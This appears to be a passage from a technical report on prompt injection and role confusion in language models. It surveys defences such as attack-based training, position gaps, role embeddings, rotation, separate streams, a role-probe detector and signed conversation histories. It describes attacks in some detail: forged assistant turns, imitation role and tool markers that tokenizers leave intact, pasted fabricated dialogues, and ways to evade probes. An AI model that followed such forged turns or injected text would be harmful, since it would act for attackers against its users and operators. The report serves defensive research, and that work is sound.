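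Wu and colleagues separately tested StruQ's two components, the reserved delimiters and the training, on Llama-2-13B. They used four attacks that tried to make the model print "hacked". One placed a forged reply and a new user turn, marked with plain-text labels, inside the data. The table shows how often the model resisted, out of 208 cases per attack. In the last column, the injected text appears at both the start and the end of the data, whereas the training examples had it only at the end.

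| Training data | Separator | Forged reply | Average of four attacks | Average, text at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Plain text | 4.8% | 50.8% | 47.1% |
| Ordinary | Reserved tokens | 7.2% | 50.6% | 50.7% |
| With attacks | Plain text | 70.2% | 92.3% | 80.5% |
| With attacks | Reserved tokens | 100% | 99.2% | 82.9% |

The reserved tokens made little difference until the training data included attacks. The combination stopped the forged reply every time with no visible loss of helpfulness, whereas the training in the ChatBug study did reduce helpfulness. But repeating the injected text at the start of the data lowered average resistance from 99% to 83%. If the model had learned to ignore every instruction in the data, the position of the injected text would not have mattered, so it must have partly learned to recognize what attacks usually look like.

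Ye and colleagues suspect the same of current commercial models. They point out that models with nearly perfect scores on injection benchmarks still fail almost every time against skilled people or programs that adapt their attacks to the defence.

### Shortcuts that look like role separation

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether hierarchy training makes a model more sensitive to roles. Their system messages told assistants in ten fields, such as finance and law, to refuse certain requests. They then added a sentence telling the model to ignore those constraints, either in the user's message or in the system message. A model that tracks roles should give that sentence more weight when it is in the system message.

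An ordinary GPT-3.5 model refused 100% of the time when the user gave the override and 74% of the time when the system did. After the researchers fine-tuned it on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%, so the training had removed nearly all of the difference between the roles. Refusing is not clearly wrong when the system message contains both a rule and its cancellation, and OpenAI's own training may have worked differently. But a benchmark that puts attacks only in the user's message would not have detected the change in how the model responds to the system message.

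Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on harmless but ambiguous examples, so that the models could not succeed by memorising attacks. In one example, the system asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The right reply is "Hypothetical", because the user's question is data to classify. The researchers then tested the models on real attacks, including prompts from Gandalf and TensorTrust, two online games in which players try to trick a model into revealing a secret or granting access.

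Llama's resistance to the four sets of attacks rose from at most 10% to between 33% and 90%. But it still followed some simple user requests, such as one to check the grammar of "Access Granted" and print the sentence if it was correct. Grammar checking resembled the tasks given in system messages during training. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the outputs hardly changed, so the model was evidently identifying the instruction by the type of task.

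The researchers added swapped examples to the training data, with replies that followed whichever instruction was now in the system message. This raised resistance to between 72% and 96%. They then found another shortcut. If the system message began with general remarks such as "You are an AI assistant", the model became much more likely to follow the user's instruction. Putting the same remarks after the main instruction reduced resistance less.

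To test whether distance from the start of the text was responsible, they inserted meaningless tokens before the main instruction. In a separate test, they left the text unchanged and altered only the numbers that encode each token's position. In both tests, the farther the system's instruction appeared to be from the start, the less the model treated it like an instruction. The model had learned to give special authority to the opening of the text, where the system message usually is. Ye and colleagues later used probes and found a similar dependence on position in GPT-OSS-20B.

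### A gap in the position numbers

Wang, Jiang and colleagues expected other shortcuts to appear even if they added more training examples to correct this second one too, so they tried to strengthen the real difference between the roles by changing the position numbers. If the last system token has position k, the first user token normally has position k + 1. Their method gives it position k + 1 + d, where d is a fixed gap, and numbers the following tokens consecutively.

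In their example, the system message is "Extract verbs from input" and the user's message begins with "Translate". Including the role markers, the system's part occupies positions 0 to 8. "Translate" would normally be at position 12, but a gap of 512 moves it to position 524. The words and their order stay the same, but every user token is 512 positions further from every system token.

The table shows the share of attacks resisted after training on the original data, before the researchers added the swapped examples.

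| Attack | Llama, normal positions | Llama, with gap | Gemma, normal positions | Gemma, with gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf, ignore instructions | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| TensorTrust, extract the system message | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| TensorTrust, force access | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap helped most with attempts to extract the system message and did almost no harm on ordinary inputs. But on Llama, the swapped examples alone raised resistance to those two TensorTrust attacks to 96% and 72%, so better data helped more than the gap. Adding the gap to training on the swapped examples improved resistance further.

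Training the vectors of the role markers changed the results by no more than five points. Wang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that pretrained models are very good at recognising the first tokens of a text and much worse at using markers, which are rare in pretraining data. That seems to conflict with Zhan and colleagues' finding that reserved tokens greatly strengthened an attack on Llama 3.1. Both can be true if a reserved marker clearly signals a new turn but does little to establish its authority.

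These experiments also use a gap only to separate one system message from one user message. A long conversation has many boundaries, and a gap of the same size at each would mark the boundary without indicating which role comes next.

### Marking every token with its role

Another approach encodes the role in the representation of every token. Normally, a token has the same starting vector wherever it appears, so the model must infer its role from the markers around it. Wu and colleagues argue that the signal from these markers can fade in a long document because only a few tokens carry it.

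As a simplified example, suppose the word "translate" has the vector (3, 1). A role embedding adds a learned vector for each role, such as (0, 1) for the user and (0, −1) for a tool, so "translate" becomes (3, 2) in a user message and (3, 0) in tool output. A rotation instead leaves the vectors of instructions unchanged and turns those of data by 90 degrees, so "translate" stays (3, 1) in an instruction but becomes (−1, 3) in data.

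| Method | "translate" in the user's instruction | "translate" in a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Markers at the boundaries only | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Added role vector | (3, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Rotation of data | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |

Either of the last two methods lets the model distinguish the two uses before it reads any other token. The server chooses the added vector or rotation from its own record of where the text came from. An attacker who types an imitation marker into a tool result cannot change that choice, so the marker receives the vector or rotation used for tool text.

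Wu and colleagues use four categories: system, user, data and output. For a token x with role h, the model's input is

e(x, h) = E_token(x) + E_segment(h)

where both terms are learned vectors. On Llama-2-13B with ordinary training data, this raised resistance to the forged reply from 7.2% with reserved tokens to 40.4%, and average resistance to the four attacks from 50.6% to 66.4%. With attacks in the training data and the injected text at both ends, the average rose from 82.9% to 90.3%.

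After ordinary training, the model still obeyed the forged reply's new instruction in about 60% of cases. Every token carried its true role, so these failures cannot be due to missing information about the source. The model had not learned to refuse instructions from that source. Training on examples of attacks taught it to do so far more effectively.

Nina Panickssery and Christopher Ackerman proposed a similar method in a January 2025 post, *Role embeddings*. They hoped that a signal on every token would also make models more robust to many-shot jailbreaks. Their paper *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) tested fine-tuning and input cleaning. Each helped somewhat, and together they greatly weakened the attack while preserving the model's ability to learn from harmless examples. This is more encouraging than Anil and colleagues' finding that safety training raised the number of examples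 an attacker needed but didn't change how quickly additional examples helped the attack. But cleaning can only remove imitation markers, so it would not affect invented exchanges that a client submits as separate messages.

### Rotating data instead of adding a vector

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) developed the rotation method in *ASIDE*. It splits each token's vector into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by 90 degrees if the token is data, so it adds no parameters. They fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks.

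The first test measured how well the models separated instructions from data. It inserted an unrelated instruction into either the instruction or the data part of the prompt, and a model scored well if it followed the inserted instruction in the instruction part but ignored it in the data part. Rotation improved the score by 12 to 44 percentage points over models that used reserved delimiters and an explanatory prompt.

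The improvement in security was smaller and less consistent. Across six models, the average success rate of the StruQ benchmark's standard attacks fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. Mistral 7B's rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6%, but Llama 2 7B's barely changed. Llama 2 7B also became slightly more vulnerable to attacks that placed text at both ends of the data. The success rate of direct attacks by the user fell by about nine percentage points on two benchmarks, barely fell on a third, and did not fall on a fourth.

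Zverev and colleagues tested whether the rotation itself was responsible by giving the injected words in a trained model's prompt their unrotated vectors, as if those words were part of the instruction. The model then followed the injection almost twice as often. Because the text and its position stayed the same, this is stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of two separately trained models.

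The researchers also trained models with Wu and colleagues' added vectors and found no consistent benefit. For Llama-2-13B on the StruQ attacks, they report success rates of 45.3% with ordinary vectors and 44.2% with added ones. Wu and colleagues' figures for the same model correspond to 49.4% and 33.7%. The two groups used different versions of the training data and chose their training settings differently. Results can also vary between runs. The ordinary version of Qwen3-8B averaged 47% on these attacks, with a standard deviation of 29 points. A modest benefit in one such study is therefore weak evidence that the method will help elsewhere.

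Rotation may work better because it preserves more of the role signal until the model decides what to do. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes at the first layer perfectly distinguished instruction tokens from data tokens with both methods. In later layers, probe accuracy with added vectors dropped to about the level of an ordinary model, while accuracy with rotation stayed higher.

### A separate stream for each role

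Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, abandon the single sequence of messages. Their models read and write several streams at once, one for each role, like columns in a table. If a user writes "Count to three" and the model begins "One, two", the user can add "slowly" in the user column at the same moment as the model writes "two" in its own. At every step, the model predicts the next token of each output stream from the earlier tokens in all of the streams:

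p(token t of stream h | all tokens before step t in every stream)

The streams are only partly separated, because each can still draw on everything that came earlier in the others. A learned vector added to each token marks which stream it belongs to, much like a role embedding, and each stream has its own position count. One-way connections between streams might improve security, but Su and colleagues leave them to future work.

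They trained two small pretrained Qwen models on the same ordinary instructions in both formats, again without examples of attacks. In testing, they placed the attacks in the user's stream.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B, one stream | Qwen2.5-7B, separate streams | Qwen3-4B, one stream | Qwen3-4B, separate streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, standard attacks | 76.0% | 42.2% | 80.7% | 41.9% |
| TensorTrust | 75.6% | 54.8% | 74.6% | 47.1% |
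| Gandalf | 97.6% | 96.2% | 98.8% | 95.7% |

Separate streams lowered the success rate of the StruQ attacks by more than 30 percentage points but made almost no difference on Gandalf. Some of the improvement may be due to a weak baseline. The StruQ attacks succeeded 76.0% of the time against the separate-streams baseline, but 60.3% of the time against Zverev and colleagues' ordinary Qwen2.5-7B with reserved delimiters and an explanatory prompt. Rotation reduced that 60.3% to 34.7%. The studies trained their models differently, so these results do not show that rotation is better, but they leave open whether separate streams are more secure than a single stream with role signals on every token.

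### Comparing the model's view with the server's record

Edelman and colleagues built a detector for role confusion instead of trying to make the model identify roles correctly. The server already records which message each token came from, and the detector compares this record with the role the model seems to assign to the token. It flags any part of a tool result that the model seems to treat as something other than tool output.

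The first method was to quote passages from the conversation and ask the model whether the user had sent them. This identified every injection in tests on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, with no false alarms. But when the injected text also told the model to attribute everything to a tool, detection fell to 0% on Gemma and 25% on Qwen. The extra questions also took a lot of compute.

The final detector uses a linear role probe, which does not depend on the model's answers. For each token in a tool result, the probe estimates how likely the model is to treat the token as tool output. A single sufficiently suspicious token triggers an alarm, because averaging over the message would let an attacker hide a short injection in a long harmless document. The probe's detection rate remained at 100% even with the instruction that had made the models answer incorrectly.

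In a broader test on AgentDojo and a set of artificial agent tasks, the probe detected over 99% of attacks without flagging any harmless conversations. The detection rate covers only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts. The researchers excluded the rest because the model could already resist them. The probe outperformed classifiers trained on examples of injections, as well as the best of more than 100 probes per model based on Ye and colleagues' design.

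#### Why random text made better probes

Edelman and colleagues trained their most effective probes on sequences of user, assistant and tool turns that had real role markers but contained tokens chosen at random from the model's vocabulary. They call the method's success surprising and do not explain it.

A likely reason is that random text contains no clues about the speaker, so a probe can learn only from the model's response to the structure of the conversation. Ye and colleagues had also removed such clues, but each of their examples was a single message or close to it, while the random conversations changed speaker many times, as real ones do. Edelman and colleagues also used 86,650 random conversations for each training run, compared with 250 source passages for the probes based on the earlier design, so the difference may partly reflect the amount and variety of data.

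This explanation is incomplete. The training conversations contained no imitation markers, so a probe could have learned to detect only the real ones. Such a probe would have matched the server on every injection and never raised an alarm. The probes did respond to imitations, which suggests that real and imitation markers affect many of the same activations in these two models. A model that processed them separately might need a different probe.

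#### Attacks without a mismatch

The detector can catch only attacks that change the role the model assigns to a piece of text. If the model correctly treats an instruction as part of a web page but follows it anyway, the assigned role matches the server's record and the detector does not flag the attack.

The probe also distinguishes only tool output from everything else, because its training grouped user and assistant text together. It therefore could not flag a user message containing an invented exchange with the assistant, like the ones Wei and colleagues used, even if the model treated part of it as its own output. A probe with separate user and assistant categories might catch this, but the researchers did not test one for that purpose.

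### Which attacks the defences have faced

Most of these experiments used fixed sets of attacks not designed to defeat the particular defence. The StruQ benchmark includes a forged reply with plain-text labels, so several methods were tested against a simple form of marker spoofing. But Edelman and colleagues point out that the studies of segment embeddings, role embeddings, position gaps and separate streams did not test imitations of the models' own reserved tokens.

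| Defence | Forged role markers | Attackers who adapt |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ-style training, as rebuilt by Wu and colleagues | Plain-text labels | Only a change in where the attack appears |
| Gap in position numbers | Not tested | Not tested |
| Segment embeddings | Plain-text labels | Limited resistance, according to Wu and colleagues |
| Rotation of data | Plain-text labels, as part of the StruQ benchmark | Not tested |
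| Separate streams | Plain-text labels, as part of the StruQ benchmark | Not tested |
| Role-probe detector | Imitations of models' own markers | One instruction designed to mislead the model's own answers |

The attacker in the last row did not try to manipulate the activations that the probe reads. Someone with a copy of an open-weight model could search for text that misleads the model but not the probe. These tests do not show how well the detector would resist such text.

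None of the experiments in the table placed a forged reply in a genuine assistant turn. Most used a single request and a single reply, so they had no earlier assistant turn to forge.

### Why a perfect role signal would not expose a forged turn

In the earlier example, a client adds a promise to rhyme to the model's stored greeting. A server with segment embeddings would add the output vector to every token of the false greeting, as it would for a real one. If a server with separate streams accepted the client's history, it would put the greeting in the assistant's stream. The role-probe detector would find no mismatch, because the server's recorded role and the role the model perceives would both be "assistant".

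Each system would label the forged text with the correct role but attribute it to the wrong author. A stronger role signal could even make the forgery more convincing, since every forged word would carry the same mark as the model's own output, although none of these studies tested this.

The signal would expose the forgery only if it distinguished replies the model generated from assistant messages that someone else supplied. Wu and colleagues' method could include another category for supplied text, and training on forged turns could teach the model not to treat that text as its own commitments. But the server could assign the category correctly only if it knew which replies were genuine, for instance by having stored or signed them.

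## Deployed systems and who keeps the conversation record

An attacker's ability to forge an earlier reply depends more on the interface than on the model. In March 2025, Microsoft said that Copilot and ChatGPT were not open to the Context Compliance Attack because both keep the conversation on their own servers. That assurance did not extend to the underlying models. The attack worked on OpenAI models such as GPT-4o and o1, which developers can reach through an API that accepts the client's version of the history.

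### Server-held conversations

OpenAI now gives developers two ways to store the conversation record on its servers. They can create a conversation object with a permanent identifier and keep adding to it, or they can name the previous response in each request and let the server retrieve the earlier turns. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default and the contents of conversation objects for longer.

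Both methods are optional. The same guide describes each request as independent and stateless, and shows developers how to send alternating user and assistant messages. Anyone with direct access to the API can still forge a turn that way. A server-held record helps when users can reach the model only through the application. OpenAI's Model Spec gives assistant messages no authority however they arrive, but a model can fail to follow the spec.

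Storing a conversation also does not prove who wrote each message. According to *New*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum about conversation objects, the server puts the stored items before each new input and saves the input and the model's output. If the input can include assistant messages, as it can in a stateless request, the stored record can contain replies that the model never wrote. To establish authorship, the server would also have to record which items the model generated.

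Anthropic's API is stateless unless the developer chooses otherwise. It accepts up to 100,000 messages per request and combines consecutive assistant messages into one turn, according to its reference page, *Create a Message*. If a client added a second assistant message, "I always answer in rhyme", after the model's real greeting, the model would receive both as a single reply, with no boundary between its own words and the client's.

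Anthropic introduced message threads as a test feature on 2 November 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The server keeps the conversation, so each request carries only the new messages. Anthropic presents the feature as a way to send less data and get faster replies. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, so it could not be used to confirm the history of a conversation resumed after that.

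### How a signed history would work

Microsoft warned that storing every user's history could be expensive and suggested signatures as a more scalable alternative. The client would keep the history, and the server would use the signature to check it for changes. Microsoft only outlined this scheme, but message authentication codes are a standard cryptographic tool for such checks.

The server holds a secret key, k. For message number i, it computes a short code:

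cᵢ = MACₖ(conversation id, i, role, text, cᵢ₋₁)

The last item, cᵢ₋₁, is the code of the previous message. Without the key, a client cannot compute the correct code for a message it has changed. An ordinary checksum would not be enough, because the client could edit the text and compute a new checksum.

The conversation from the beginning of this report can serve as an example. The codes here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

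| Message | Role | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user | Hi there! | 4c1 |
| 2 | assistant | Nice to meet you! | a90 |
| 3 | user | Can I ask a question? | e37 |

1. The first message arrives. The server computes 4c1, the model writes its greeting, and the server computes a90 from the greeting and 4c1. It returns the greeting with both codes.
2. The client sends back messages 1 and 2 with their codes, and adds message 3 without one.
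3. The server recomputes the first two codes. If both match, it accepts message 3 as new text from the user and computes e37.
4. The model replies, and the server returns the reply with its own code and e37.

On the next request, the server would respond to changes as follows:

| Change made by the client | Caught? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The greeting gains a promise to answer in rhyme | Yes | The new text does not match a90 |
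| The greeting's role changes to user | Yes | The code covers the role |
| The greeting disappears but message 3 stays | Yes | e37 depends on a90 |
| A greeting from another conversation replaces this one | Yes | The conversation id differs |
| The client adds an assistant message without a code | Yes | The server accepts uncoded text only as user text |
| The client drops everything after the greeting | No | The shorter history was valid earlier |
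| The client pastes an invented dialogue into its next user message | No | The user did send that text |

The previous message's code matters when a client drops the end of a conversation and continues it differently. Suppose in one version the user asks "Do you like tea?" and the assistant says yes, and in another the user asks about coffee and the assistant says no. Both answers have the same conversation id and message number, so without the previous message's code, a client could attach the "yes" to the question about coffee.

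A server could prevent clients from dropping the end of a conversation by storing the newest code, but it would then be keeping data for every conversation again. Users also benefit from going back and asking for a different answer. An attacker could do the same to discard a refused exchange and try another question, as Tang and colleagues' attack did. Signatures would stop the other part of that attack, which rewrote the model's replies to remove their warnings.

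Signatures cannot stop a user from pasting a fabricated dialogue into a message, because the server would correctly record it as user text. Wei and colleagues' attack worked because models treated such text as real history anyway, so a provider with a perfect signature scheme would still need a model that distinguishes between roles.

### What Anthropic's signatures cover

Anthropic already runs a similar system, but it protects Claude's reasoning, not its replies. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* (2025) describes a cryptographic signature on each block of reasoning, which the server uses to check that Claude generated the block. The design suits a stateless API because the client can hold the reasoning between requests.

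Today the signature contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. The developer sees a summary or an empty field. When the client returns the block, the server decrypts the copy to rebuild the reasoning for the model and ignores any text the client has typed into an empty field. An attacker therefore cannot forge Claude's reasoning just by writing in the reasoning field. The forgeries Ye and colleagues tested were in user messages and web pages, where this check does not apply.

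In August 2026, Anthropic began tying each reasoning block to the conversation before it. Its developer guide *Preserved thinking* explains that the server checks whether the system prompt, tool list and all earlier messages are unchanged. Each block also records the reasoning block before it, forming a chain like the one in the example.

A client can add messages at the end or remove the oldest reasoning blocks without causing an error. If it edits, reorders or deletes an earlier message, or removes a reasoning block from the middle, every later reasoning block fails the check. A changed image can also cause a failure, even if its link stays the same, because the server compares the image's contents. When a check fails, the server rejects the request by default, but developers can ask it to drop the affected reasoning and continue.

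The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies by default only to accounts created since 31 August.

Anthropic introduced the check to prevent distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output, rather than to stop jailbreaks. Its support article *Preserved thinking* gives this reason. Without the check, a user could get Claude to print the reasoning inside an encrypted block by changing the conversation in front of it.

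A forged reply can still pass because the server runs the check only on reasoning blocks, not on ordinary assistant messages. Anthropic allows developers to send histories without reasoning blocks, and its recommended way to shorten a long conversation is to start again with a written summary and no earlier reasoning.

### The ban on prefills and its exception

Anthropic has been stricter about response prefills, which Claude 4.6 and later models reject even with reasoning turned off. Anthropic plans to retire Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026 and Opus 4.5 in January 2027, which will leave Haiku 4.5 as the only model on its current list that accepts prefills.

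The API reference describes one exception. If a refusal stops a model partway through a reply, the server can issue a token that makes a retry on another model cheaper. The client may then send the unfinished reply as a final assistant message, and the token authorises that single prefill. The retry must come from the same organisation within five minutes, repeat the original request and contain the partial text the server already sent. By default, any mismatch causes an error.

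In this narrow case, Anthropic requires ordinary assistant text to match what its model produced. A similar requirement for whole histories would block the Context Compliance Attack on its API, but it would also affect many developers who edit histories for good reasons.

### What developers would lose

Some edits improve the model's work. A developer may put worked examples in assistant turns, or correct a wrong date in an earlier reply so the model does not build on it. Anthropic's guide mentions programs that add a short reminder after each batch of tool results and delete it before the next request, so reminders do not pile up. Others update the time in the system prompt, or remove a tool when the user switches to a read-only mode.

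Cost is another reason to store the conversation locally. In *Responses API*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer attached retrieved documents to every turn and found that the server-held chain carried all the old documents forward. The developer considered keeping the conversation locally and sending only the last few messages, which would give up the benefit of the server's record. OpenAI's guide confirms that the company bills for all earlier input in a chain each time.

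A protected history can also make it harder to switch models during a conversation. Each Claude model can read the reasoning of only certain others. On Anthropic's API, a conversation keeps its earlier reasoning when it moves from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.1 but loses it in the other direction. The visible replies remain, but the new model may have to repeat reasoning that the old one had already done.

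Anthropic offers developers alternatives to the most common edits to earlier parts of a conversation. If a workspace becomes read-only halfway through a session, the developer can add a system message saying so at that point instead of changing the original instructions. A temporary reminder can expire after the next user message while its text stays in the record. Developers can add and withdraw tools in the same way. These methods leave the earlier conversation unchanged and put the developer's words under a role meant for the developer.

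Sample replies could be handled the same way, much as the original ChatML documentation recommended. A server could sign them as client-supplied and label them differently from the model's own replies. However, the server could not guarantee that a model would give the labelled samples less weight.

Researchers need editable histories to test these attacks. Microsoft added its attack to PyRIT, a free toolkit for testing AI systems, so that other companies could try it on their own products. Wang and colleagues could measure how Claude responds to forged turns only because they could insert them. Napa and colleagues could not test the strongest closed models because those models' reasoning was locked. If providers locked every history, outside testers would need separate access to check how a model handles a forgery that gets past the lock.

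Signing also makes a service harder to operate, because every server that may receive a conversation has to be able to check it. On 23 January 2026, Claude users began getting errors about invalid signatures. In its public incident log, *Elevated errors* (2026), Anthropic advised them not to mix traffic between its API and the cloud services of Amazon and Google, since each worked normally on its own. After the repair, reasoning received on one platform during the fault could still cause an error on another.

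### Tokenizers on hosted open-weight models

A company that hosts an open-weight model can store or sign conversation histories like any other provider. It also has to encode typed imitations of role markers as ordinary subwords, usually by turning on an option in Hugging Face's tokenizers. Zhan and colleagues examined how much that option covers in the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face's site.

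Many of the 400 models share tokenizer settings, so there were only 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of them, the option left intact some tool-protocol tokens, which mark where a tool call or tool result begins and ends. These 33 configurations belonged to 255 of the models, or about 64%.

The gap exists because the option re-encodes only the vocabulary entries that the configuration file marks as special. Many developers add the tool markers as ordinary extra tokens, so the tokenizer still turns a typed copy into the single real token, with no error or warning. An operator who tests the option on the user and system turn markers would see it work and could assume that it covers every marker.

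These leftover tokens are enough to strengthen an attack. Zhan and colleagues built forged blocks from tool markers alone and, as in their main experiment, compared real tokens with subwords that spell the same text. The real tokens raised the attack success rate by 9.4 to 19.9 percentage points on every tested model that had them. This gap is smaller than the one for role markers in three of their four model families, but it affects the channel agents use to read text from strangers.

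A programmer can skip the search for reserved strings by calling the inner part of the tokenizer directly, but this loses leading spaces and some accents in other text and returns nothing for emoji. The programmer may miss these errors because they are likely to test only the markers themselves, on which the method seems to work.

The researchers' encoder processes trusted and untrusted text separately. For untrusted text, it skips only the tokenizer step that looks for reserved strings. The server must not join everything into one string and tokenize it again, since that would turn imitation markers into real ones. It must also track which parts of the prompt came from outside. One model, Kimi K2, needed a further adjustment because its tool markers are part of the basic vocabulary.

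The audit counts configurations, so it does not measure how many services are vulnerable. A popular model may run mostly on private machines, and a company may filter its inputs by other means. The figures also exclude closed models and hosted services that reject reserved strings before they reach the tokenizer. They do show that, for most of these models, turning on the usual option is not enough to protect an agent.

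### Models on private machines

None of these measures restricts someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. That person controls the message list, the template and the tokenizer, so they can give the model any sequence of tokens. They can also delete any signature check from the surrounding software.

Microsoft suggests that developers could redesign locally run models to reject any history without a valid signature. This would be difficult to enforce. The model's new replies would also need signatures, so the signing key would have to be on the owner's machine, where the owner could use it to sign a forged history. If a remote server held the key instead, the model would no longer run independently. Anyone with the weights could also retrain the model or remove the signature check. For private use, any resistance to forged histories has to come from the model's training,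 which the owner can also change.

### What incident reports can establish

The visible failures of these protections have often hurt ordinary users. In *Bug*, a report on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity described sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 that ran normally for several turns, then stopped with an error that prefills are not supported. One session used 130 credits and produced nothing useful before it crashed. The user suspected that Antigravity had put an assistant message at the end of the message list.

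That explanation fits the error, but it is the user's inference, and confirming it would require inspecting the request that Antigravity sent. The report also doesn't show how many sessions failed, because people whose sessions worked had no reason to write.

Reports of a chatbot confusing its own words with the user's are even harder to interpret, because a screenshot doesn't show what caused the error. Suppose an assistant proposes a blue logo and later says, "As you asked, I made the logo blue." The model may have confused the roles, the application may have given the proposal the wrong role label, or the model may have tracked the roles correctly and still made a false statement.

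Summaries make a model likely to confuse who said what, even when all the software works as intended. Anthropic's recommended method for shortening a conversation puts a summary of the whole session in a user message, along with the next instruction. If the assistant had proposed a blue logo, that proposal would now appear in the user's message, and a model that followed the role marker exactly would credit the user with the idea.

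To tell these explanations apart, an investigator needs the exact input the model received, including its tokens and any text the interface hides, such as the tags that distorted some of Wang and colleagues' results. Zhan and colleagues similarly recommend that studies of template attacks report token numbers as well as text.

Attacks could be common even if nobody reports them, because on a stateless API a forged history looks like any other, including one that a developer has edited for a legitimate reason. A provider that logged its model's output in every conversation could find forged assistant messages by comparing them with the log, but it could also have used that comparison to reject them when they arrived.
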